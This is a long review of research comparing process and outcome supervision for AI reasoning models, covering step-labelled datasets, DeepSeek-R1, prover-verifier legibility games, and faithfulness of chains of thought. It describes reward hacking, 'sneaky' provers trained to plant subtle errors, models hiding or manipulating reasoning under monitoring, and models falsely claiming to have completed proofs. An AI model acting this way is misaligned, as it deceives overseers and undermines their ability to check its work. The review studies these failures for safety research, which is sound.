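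The idea of a negative alignment tax remains attractive. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. They may well be right. But when a method is supposed to help with both, the gain in capability is much easier to measure, and people can treat it as evidence of a gain in safety that nobody has tested.

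### What the step labels owed to the answer key

The PRM outperformed a reward model trained on the answer key, but the PRM's training also relied on the key. OpenAI gave its labellers the final answers to help them correct their own misunderstandings. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI did not give them worked solutions, which might have biased them towards one method.

OpenAI also used the answer key to decide which solutions were worth labelling. At first, labellers saw alternative next steps for each problem, and 85.1% of the solutions in that phase ended in the right answer. OpenAI then switched to solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM scored highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, and the share ending in the right answer fell to 13.2%. In simulations with the small models, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. If the same ratio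 held for the human labels, matching PRM800K with randomly selected solutions would have taken about two million labels.

As a result, most of the labelled solutions contained a mistake that was already evident from checking the final answer against the key, and the labellers' contribution was to find it. The safety argument is mainly about mistakes that this check misses because the final answer is right. What a PRM learns from solutions with wrong answers may well transfer to these mistakes. The success of the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions suggests that it did, since OpenAI attributed their advantage over answer checking to better treatment of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But PRM800K offered few direct examples of such solutions, because only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer.

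An invented example gives an idea of what step labels would be worth without a key, as in the forecasts and policy decisions of *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Suppose a labeller notices 60% of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. A sound ten-step solution then gets through with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%. A solution with one wrong step gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 33%. If half of all solutions are flawed,

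flawed share of approved solutions = 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.82) ≈ 29%

If the labeller had an answer key, and flaws always led to a wrong answer, they would know which solutions were flawed and could keep looking until they found the mistake. Length makes matters worse, since the same labeller would approve only about 13% of sound 100-step solutions.

Labels this poor could still be useful if the errors were random, because a reward model trained on many labels can average them out, but it cannot correct for a mistake that fools most labellers. OpenAI selected solutions with convincing mistakes for labelling, but it used the answer key to find them. Without an answer key, a developer could still ask people to check the solutions that the PRM scores highest, but would not know which were wrong, and a labeller who found no mistake would not know whether to look again.

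Outcome supervision would also suffer without an answer key. Lightman and colleagues pointed out that when nobody can look up the answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, and a labeler who has found it can report its location with almost no extra work. So outside mathematics, step labels would be less accurate than in PRM800K, but outcome labels would lose their main advantage, which is that they need no human labeling. The MATH experiment does not show which effect is larger.

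### Two views of spurious solutions

OpenAI says that MATH arguably over-emphasises spurious solutions, which seems to conflict with DeepMind's view that mathematics has few of them. This is partly because GSM8K has fewer spurious solutions than MATH, but also because the two teams were concerned with different gaps between process and outcome supervision.

OpenAI's remark is about the gap in performance between the ORM and the PRM. An ORM's training labels mark every solution with a right answer as good. If the rate that Zheng and colleagues later found for MATH applied to OpenAI's training data, 18.8% of the ORM's positive labels would belong to flawed solutions. The ORM would learn to accept lucky guesses and invalid shortcuts, most of which give wrong answers on other problems. In a domain where right answers are harder to reach by accident, its labels would be more accurate and the PRM's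 lead would probably shrink. For this reason, Lightman and colleagues considered the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline, though they encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions.

DeepMind's view is about the gap in safety between the two methods. That gap depends on whether flawed work reliably earns more reward than sound work, as manipulation can. Mathematics has few spurious solutions of that dangerous kind, even though almost one in five correct answers on MATH comes with a wrong step.

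Both views can therefore be right. If they are, results on MATH may overstate how much process supervision improves scores and understate how much it could improve behaviour under competent graders. The overstatement is limited, because step labels beat even the whole-solution verdicts, which had removed most of the harm from spurious solutions.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answers

OpenAI's conclusion about performance did not hold up as long as its ranking result. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described a successful reasoning model whose training on mathematics used no PRM. The first version, R1-Zero, received one reward for a final answer that matched the key and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On the 500 MATH problems that Lightman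 and colleagues had set aside, OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2% by choosing from 1,860 attempts at each problem. R1-Zero answered 95.9% of them correctly at the first attempt, and the finished R1 answered 97.3%.

Better underlying models account for much of that improvement. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1 but is not a reasoning model, already scored 90.2% on these problems. The MATH problems had also been public for years. V3 scored only 39.2% on AIME, which separates the two models better. DeepSeek published no figures from its attempt to use PRMs, so there is no controlled comparison in which answer rewards did better. R1 did show that a developer could reach a very high level without step labels.

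DeepSeek's first reason for dropping PRMs was the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning. OpenAI's generator wrote solutions in which each line advanced the argument, whereas R1-Zero learned to try an approach, re-examine it and start again. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an early version squared both sides, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and re-evaluated its work from the beginning. OpenAI's labelling procedure ended at the first bad step, so it would have left everything after an error unlabelled, including the correction.

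Multiplying step scores also works badly for such text. R1 generated an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition questions, which is about 300 steps at 30 tokens per step. If a PRM gives every step a 99% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and a 300-step solution scores 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lightman and colleagues had noticed a slight bias against long solutions, but their solutions were short enough that it mattered little.

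DeepSeek's other complaints, about judging steps and about reward hacking, were partly about resources. It said that models did not label steps well enough, that human labelling would not scale, and that retraining a PRM takes extra resources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes reward hacking as learning to write steps that look correct to the PRM but are not, and suggests that step rewards might also have kept R1 from learning to correct itself.

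DeepSeek acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which is close to what OpenAI had tested. The two results are consistent because a PRM can be the best judge of a model's solutions and still be a poor target for training that model. The claim of a negative alignment tax requires PRMs to work for both judging and training.

R1's training was not purely outcome-based either. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. To make the reasoning easier to read, it also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A separate reward model judged the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek warned that its method depends on a reliable way to check answers and generalises poorly to open-ended writing. It used learned models of human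 preference only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Whether outcome labels are inherently weaker

R1's success could mean that DeepSeek had enough computing power to overcome a real disadvantage of outcome labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argued in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the disadvantage may not be fundamental. They proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from total rewards takes about as much data as learning from step rewards.

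Their method resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals. One receipt is not enough, but many different baskets narrow the prices down. In the same way, a learner can look for step rewards whose sums match the total scores of many solutions, and then use those estimates as if someone had labelled the steps. The error in predicting how well a new model will score is at most about

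H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes an action in a given situation to how often the model that produced the data did.

C compares single actions, not whole solutions. Suppose the situation at each of ten steps doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action at every step. The ratio for each action is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Researchers had thought that the amount of data needed for outcome supervision had to depend on the whole-sequence ratio, which grows exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues showed that it can be bounded using the single-action ratio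 instead.

The result assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates and that the data covers what the new model will do, which limits what it means for language models. The comparison also ignores factors that grow as a power of the solution's length. Under this bound, the data needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the length, so a solution 30 times as long needs 27,000 times as much data. Process supervision also has length factors, so this figure doesn't measure the difference between the methods, but the comparison could miss a real difference by ignoring these factors.

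Coverage is the more serious difficulty. The proof gains its advantage when many solutions pass through the same situation. For a language model, the situation is all the text it has written so far, and two long solutions rarely share that. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that their measure essentially reduces to the one for whole sequences when applied to single tokens.

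The theorem also assumes that the outcome score is the sum of the true step rewards. A benchmark with an answer key easily meets this assumption if every step gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets 1 if the answer is right. But those rewards don't reflect whether the reasoning is sound. The theorem is about how efficiently a learner can pursue one goal from two kinds of feedback. It cannot show that rewarding right answers produces sound steps, because right answers and sound steps are different goals.

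A second result in the paper explains a common substitute for human step labels. Starting from a given step, a developer can let a model finish the solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The step's "advantage" is the change it makes:

advantage = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

If the chance of success goes from 40% to 10%, then to 60% and finally to 100%, the advantages are −0.3, +0.5 and +0.4. They add up to 0.6, the final result (1) minus the initial chance (0.4). For a given problem, maximising the total advantage is therefore the same as maximising the outcome. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage can serve as an optimal process reward, while rewarding the chance of success after each step can lead to a worse policy. In the example, those chances add up to 1.7, and a model could increase the total by adding steps that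 leave a high chance of success unchanged.

Researchers often call a model trained on such scores a process reward model, but it lacks the safety benefits claimed for human step labels. Its scores measure whether a step makes success more likely, not whether a person would endorse it. If deceiving a user raised the chance of a good outcome, the deceptive step would have a positive advantage.

### How developers train reasoning models in 2026

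The standard way to train reasoning models is now to reward checked outcomes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits these models' recent progress to reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, and notes that the check is exact in mathematics and code but only a proxy nearly everywhere else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a model can exploit flaws in a learned reward. Developers now use tasks with answer keys for much of their training as well as their testing.

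Researchers are still working on step rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes they are useful and examines how to add them to GRPO without losing the reliability of checked answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found a setting where outcome-only rewards stopped providing a useful signal within a few training steps.

A better PRM would not remove every problem, however. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained a small model to cite the features behind a decision, and a program scored its citations without error. The first version of the reward gave more weight to including every relevant feature than to leaving out irrelevant ones, and within 25 training steps the model was padding its lists. Its reward rose by 0.012, while the share of lists with no unnecessary features fell from 58% to 33%. The fault was in the formula that combined the scores. MATH could not have revealed this kind of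 failure, because OpenAI never trained its generator on the PRM's scores.

OpenAI now argues for leaving the reasoning unsupervised. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has tried to do this since it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. If training rewards only the results, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought, and people can read the chain for warning signs. Pachocki dates the first results that made OpenAI confident in this kind of training to mid-2023, about when the company announced its work on process supervision.

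In 2023, OpenAI said that process supervision was safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of. The newer argument is that a model rewarded this way may learn to write what its graders want to read. Which is right depends largely on whether the written steps are faithful, meaning that they are the steps that produce the answer. If they are, correcting them corrects the model. But if the model can reason in one way and write in another, grading the text may only make it look better, and also makes it less reliable as evidence of how the model reasons. The MATH experiment could not distinguish the two cases because it never rewarded a model for its steps or checked whether they were faithful.

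Developers have sometimes graded models' chains of thought during training by mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened with several of the company's released models. It found no clear loss in how well people could monitor them, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A similar mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the cot*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

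Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. In such work, a developer can no longer clearly separate the process from the outcome.

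## Can people follow the solutions? Legibility experiments on mathematics

OpenAI's comparison counted right answers, and DeepMind's also counted wrong steps. Neither measured how easily an ordinary reader would notice a mistake, so the claim that process supervision produces reasoning people can follow needs separate evidence.

A step can be correct without helping a reader check the solution. The answer to the problem about Tom's marbles is 7, so a solution that only says "there are 7 groups" contains no mistake, but a reader would have to solve the problem to check it. OpenAI's scoring rule even favours such a line over a full explanation, because it is slightly biased against long solutions.

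Rewards for steps can also encourage padding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small models that earned a reward for every sentence that agreed with a given text. They began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, and the researchers had to penalise sentences that closely resembled earlier ones. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), PRMs also often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, partly because correct steps outnumber wrong ones in training data such as PRM800K. If people find the same steps plausible, training a model on those scores could make its mistakes harder to see.

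*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) points out that checking a solution is also a different task from solving the problem. An explanation doesn't always make checking easier. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to MATH problems, eight without the model's explanation and eight with it. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the explanations may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. These students could probably solve many of the problems themselves, and an overseer who can't do that depends much more on the explanation.

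### A game between a large model and a small one

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to train directly for legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large "prover" model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to GSM8K problems that a much smaller "verifier" model could judge. In most of the experiments they describe, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

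Ideally, the prover and verifier would satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the team aimed for an approximation.

Training alternated between the two models. First the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier versions of the prover. Then the prover trained by reinforcement learning to write solutions that the verifier scored highly. Its prompt assigned it either a helpful role, in which those solutions had to be correct, or a "sneaky" role, in which they had to be incorrect. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw and presented it as a study aid for the user. The next verifier also trained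 on these deceptive solutions, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions in one role. If V is the verifier's score for a solution and V′ is that score minus the average for the batch, then

reward = c × r × V′ if V′ is above 0

reward = −1 otherwise

where c is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose a batch of four solutions gets the scores 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5.

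| Verifier's score (V) | Score minus average (V′) | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.5 | Right | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets −1 for the right answer in the third row, which is worse than the −0.5 it gets for the wrong answer in the second. The rule therefore sometimes rewards being convincing more than being correct. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately because training went better with it. They also tried giving the verifier's score to every solution that fitted its role and a fixed penalty of −2 to every solution that didn't. With that rule, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly became easy to tell apart. They suspected that the verifier was learning to recognise two writing styles, which taught it little about finding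 mistakes.

The method also needed a suitable difference in size between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, training became unstable and the prover wrote pages of empty phrases. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether people could follow the solutions, the team recruited 75 judges and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The judges could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. Each judge saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours and received no feedback. The team collected nearly 16,000 judgments and excluded four judges who did no better than chance.

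Some of the solutions came from a prover trained only on whether its final answers were right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the judges were slower with these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as with ones the model wrote before this training. The effect was largest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most. This is better evidence against outcome rewards than the language mixing in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, because people tried to check the solutions and did worse.

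The game between prover and verifier avoided most of this damage. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the judges assessed its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was much more accurate than the model the team had started from, and its solutions were about as legible. The starting model had learned from mathematics written by people, so its style was already readable.

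The prover trained for legibility also gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two figures as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. OpenAI's earlier finding of a negative alignment tax doesn't contradict it, because that experiment only counted right answers.

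The sneaky prover's solutions show what an overseer might face. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36, which anyone checking the arithmetic would notice. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses the 5 from the question where it should use a 3.

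Wrong solutions often contain no wrong calculation, even when no one has trained the model to deceive. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of the failed mathematical solutions it examined contained no false equation. Many had misread the question or followed the wrong plan. A reader who checks each line by itself, as a hurried judge may, will miss such mistakes.

People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a potentially flawed pilot study. Ten judges had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. The same pilot supplied the human results for training with a verifier as large as the prover, and for training that rewarded only the verifier's score. In the latter, the verifier became somewhat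 harder to fool, but the judges did not become significantly more accurate.

The main study did not have these flaws, and half the solutions it showed were wrong. But those wrong solutions came from provers that were meant to produce correct ones. The study is good evidence that the game helps people find unintended mistakes, but whether it helps them find deliberate ones remains open.

### How far this applies to oversight

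The experiment is better evidence about overseers who are short of time than about overseers who are weaker than the system. The judges had 45 seconds, enough to read about 180 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, so some of the damage from correctness-only training may have come from solutions being too long to read in time. With ten minutes and a sheet of paper, most of the judges could have checked any GSM8K solution, or ignored it and solved the problem themselves. Extra time wouldn't be enough for an overseer who could never have solved the problem, as may be the case with some research proofs written by AI.

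The small verifier is a better stand-in because it really was less capable than the prover. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped the verifier also helped people. However, the verifier learned from an answer key, which also determined the prover's rewards. The researchers expected the method to be less useful where such answers are hard or expensive to collect, and hoped that legible writing learned on checkable problems would carry over to others. They trained on only one dataset, so they did not test this.

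The team apparently also used the answer key to score the judges. The judges were told to assess the whole solution, but the team sorted solutions by their final answers, so a judge who correctly rejected a solution with a right answer but wrong steps would have been marked wrong. That probably made little difference on GSM8K, where few solutions are of this kind, but it means the study measured how well people detect wrong answers, which an answer key can do for them.

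The experiment shows that rewarding only right answers can make solutions hard to follow, which supports half of the case for process supervision. It didn't test the other half, that rewarding good steps would keep solutions readable, because it used no step labels. Its remedy needed only final answers and a small verifier, so process supervision isn't the only possible way to get legible solutions.

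This loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because the model had to use one text both to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and training a second, a translator, to write up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of the test problems right alone and 56.9% with the translator. A prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs got 22.3%.

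Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the translated solutions, so they showed that accuracy survived but not that legibility improved. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness, but keeping the answer is a much weaker property than explaining how the solver got it. A translator can write a clear and valid solution unrelated to the solver's working. This is fine for readers who only want to know whether the answer is right, but it removes the evidence that others would need to learn how the solver reached it.

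### Solutions that help weaker models

In 2026, researchers measured legibility without training for it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and let them finish the problem. They assumed that reasoning is legible if each additional part of it helps a weaker model reach the right answer. They call the result transfer utility, and its main version is an average:

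transfer utility = (A₂ + A₄ + … + A₁₀₀) ÷ 50

Aₓ is the small models' accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps. If accuracy stays at 20% until the last tenth of the reasoning and then jumps to 100%, transfer utility is about 28%. If it climbs steadily from 20% to 100%, transfer utility is about 60%.

The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They left out proprietary models such as GPT-5, whose developers show users only summaries of the reasoning. The problems came from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the logic puzzles in the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. To compare the 12 models fairly, the researchers used only problems that all the stronger models had solved. The readers were two other models, with 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Six of the 12 models illustrate the results.

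| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that the most capable models write reasoning that suits strong readers but helps weak ones less. The overall rankings of the 12 models support this only weakly. The correlation between those rankings is about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 do well on both measures. A safer conclusion is that more accurate models are not necessarily more legible.

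Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They used AI raters to test whether explanations from seven models helped a reader separate right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models' explanations tended to help least, mainly because these models also gave convincing explanations for their wrong answers. Training on human preferences seemed to add to the problem. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of hard-to-spot wrong answers the raters caught on GSM8K from 71.7% to 60.2%.

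The experiments differ on whether longer solutions are more legible. Kirchner's human judges, who had 45 seconds, tended to do worse on longer solutions. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer reasoning correlated with higher transfer utility (0.68), because their small models could read everything and benefited from steps that an expert would skip. A solution can therefore be legible to one overseer and not to another, and a single legibility score may hide this.

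The researchers also tested whether a weak model could find mistakes in a solution, which is different from being able to finish one. They planted errors in the reasoning and asked a small model to judge whether each solution was correct. On MATH, models with higher transfer utility caused far fewer false alarms (a correlation of 0.90 with the share of flagged solutions that were really wrong). On GPQA, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. They think the small model lacked the scientific knowledge it needed, which clear reasoning could not supply. Testing only on mathematics would have made the relationship seem more general than it is.

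Natural mistakes were harder to catch than planted ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the small model's score for finding errors on MATH, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.83 on planted mistakes to 0.47 on natural ones. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.80. The natural mistakes came from problems that most of the models got wrong, so harder problems may explain part of the drop.

The most relevant result for process supervision concerns a PRM that Alibaba built for mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues averaged its scores for the steps of each solution and compared them with transfer utility, over 36 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was 0.016 across all solutions and −0.046 on problems that all the models had solved. The PRM's scores therefore gave almost no indication of how useful a model's steps were to a weaker reader.

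That is evidence against treating PRM scores as a measure of legibility. It doesn't show that training on step labels fails to improve legibility, because the researchers only scored existing solutions. Two of the three datasets were outside the PRM's field. The experiments also had no human readers, so it's unclear how well transfer utility predicts what a person can follow.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

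A person can follow a solution and still learn nothing about how the model found the answer. In mathematics this is often harmless, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But when a model advises on business decisions, its written reasons may be sound even though something it leaves out, such as a preference for whatever the user wants to hear, determines the advice. Mathematics benchmarks therefore make faithfulness look less important than it is.

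Mathematics problems can still reveal unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for North American undergraduates. The researchers kept only the solutions with right answers. A language model then picked out the steps on which each answer seemed to depend and answered eight questions about each step, including whether it was obviously invalid, whether it made the answer easier to reach and whether the writer ever admitted the flaw. A person reviewed every flagged solution.

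In one solution, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … , which grows without limit. It applied a formula that holds only for sums that approach a finite value, got −2, and still reached the correct answer, 17/21. In another, it had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works.

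Arcuschin and colleagues call such steps unfaithful illogical shortcuts. They appeared in 13 of Claude's 69 correct solutions (18.8%) without extended reasoning and in 5 of 114 (4.4%) with it. The rates were lower for DeepSeek's models, at 3 in 81 for V3 and 2 in 172 for R1. In this test, the models that had trained on checked answers took shortcuts less often, contrary to what critics of outcome supervision might expect. The totals depend heavily on the judge, though. A newer Claude model flagged 24 of the same 69 solutions and 26 of the 114, so the original figures are best read as a minimum. The gap between reasoning and other models remained.

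A bad argument may faithfully report bad reasoning. To rule this out, the team asked the models to judge their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude recognised an illogical step in all 13 of its flawed solutions, which the team took as a sign that it had known the step was illogical. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so this is weak evidence. The most likely explanation may be that the model had some idea of the answer, from memory, pattern recognition or a good guess, that the text doesn't show. The team still found shortcuts in solutions to problems released after the models' training data ended, so memory can't easily explain them all.

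They also had Claude solve the 13 problems twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 had the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. Even on these problems, chosen because a shortcut had worked on each of them before, a bad step usually led to a wrong answer, as DeepMind's researchers expected of mathematics. An outcome reward would have discouraged most of the shortcuts but reinforced the 5 that worked.

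A more direct way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to change one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, altered a single step, and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, the altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, the model continued with the correct reasoning. The error spread in 40.9% of cases on a set of harder reasoning tasks, and in 64.5% on difficult arithmetic.

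The original question was still in the model's context, so the model may have recalculated what it needed without writing it out. The result suggests that on easy problems the written steps have little effect on the answer, though it doesn't prove that the model made no use of its own step when it first wrote the solution. The GSM8K models of 2021, by contrast, solved far fewer problems without written steps. GSM8K may therefore have become a poor benchmark for studying process supervision, since correcting such steps may change only what the model writes.

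### What step labels can reveal about unwritten reasoning

If a model's answer is right but one of its steps is labelled wrong, the written argument does not establish the answer. The model either was lucky or relied on something it didn't write, and the label isn't enough to tell which. Labels are less informative when every step is valid, because the model could have worked through the steps or decided on the answer first and then written a good argument for it. For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues think written reasoning is more useful for rejecting doubtful answers than for certifying good ones.

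Training on step labels makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose a labeller penalises Claude for setting 2 + 4 + 8 + … equal to −2. Claude might learn to restrict the sum to triples that are the sides of a triangle, as the problem requires. It might instead keep whatever led it to 17/21 and learn to write a more convincing derivation. If both derivations are valid, they get the same labels. Researchers need a different kind of test to distinguish these outcomes, such as altering a step, as Jia and Mu did, or cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did.

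Better labels would not remove the difficulty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. The program tests the arithmetic and whether each step uses the quantities that the problem requires. In one example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the manatees where it should add the glands gets the right number for the wrong reason, and only a check on what each quantity means catches the error.

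Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model entirely on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On new problems of that size, nearly all its right answers came with valid steps. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its right answers had invalid steps, and more than half of those passed every check on form and arithmetic. The training had not rewarded the model for hiding anything. Training on valid solutions did not ensure valid reasoning on harder problems of the same kind.

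In another experiment, models were trained on problems paired with solutions to other problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, but they answered 82% of ordinary test problems correctly, including nearly all of those with four operations or fewer. They must have worked out the answers without relying on the meaning of what they wrote. They could no longer manage without meaningful steps on problems with 15 operations, where their accuracy fell to about 20%, close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

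Even then, the steps didn't have to be readable. A model trained on solutions with lightly shuffled words wrote no valid solutions, but it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean solutions.

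## Olympiad proofs: mathematics without an answer to check

Many problems in advanced contests require a proof, so there is no final answer for a program to check. In the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), one of the hardest American high-school contests, contestants must prove that for any positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d whenever n is odd and large enough. A full solution has to cover every k, but the proof for k = 2 is short. Dividing n² by 2n gives (n − 1)/2 with remainder n, so the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both are greater than d once n is greater than 2d + 1.

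Contestants know that the statement they must prove is true, so they earn credit only for the argument, which someone has to read to grade. Proof problems have no answer key but are still mathematics, so they differ only slightly from the benchmarks that DeepMind and OpenAI used.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the contest's six problems. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on the problems. The four graders had all belonged to a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of 7 points, using a scheme the researchers had written. On the problem about digits, a solution earned 1 point for stating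 a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound, and 1 for showing how large n must be.

DeepSeek-R1, which had solved nearly all of OpenAI's 500 MATH problems, averaged 2.0 points out of 42 on the USAMO. Six other models did no better, and only one of the 168 attempts by these seven models earned full marks. The other four models averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points. The highest-scoring model was an updated R1, released about two months after the contest, when the problems were already public.

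Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models claimed success almost every time. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3. The models' most common failure was faulty logic, and they often called a crucial step trivial instead of proving it.

Some of the models' habits would do less harm in a contest with numerical answers. They would check a few small cases, notice a pattern and assert that it always held. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k that make a certain expression a whole number for every n. Alibaba's QwQ found that every even k works, but then gave 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards a boxed answer. That is plausible, but they had no similar model with different training for comparison.

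### Right answers, invalid proofs

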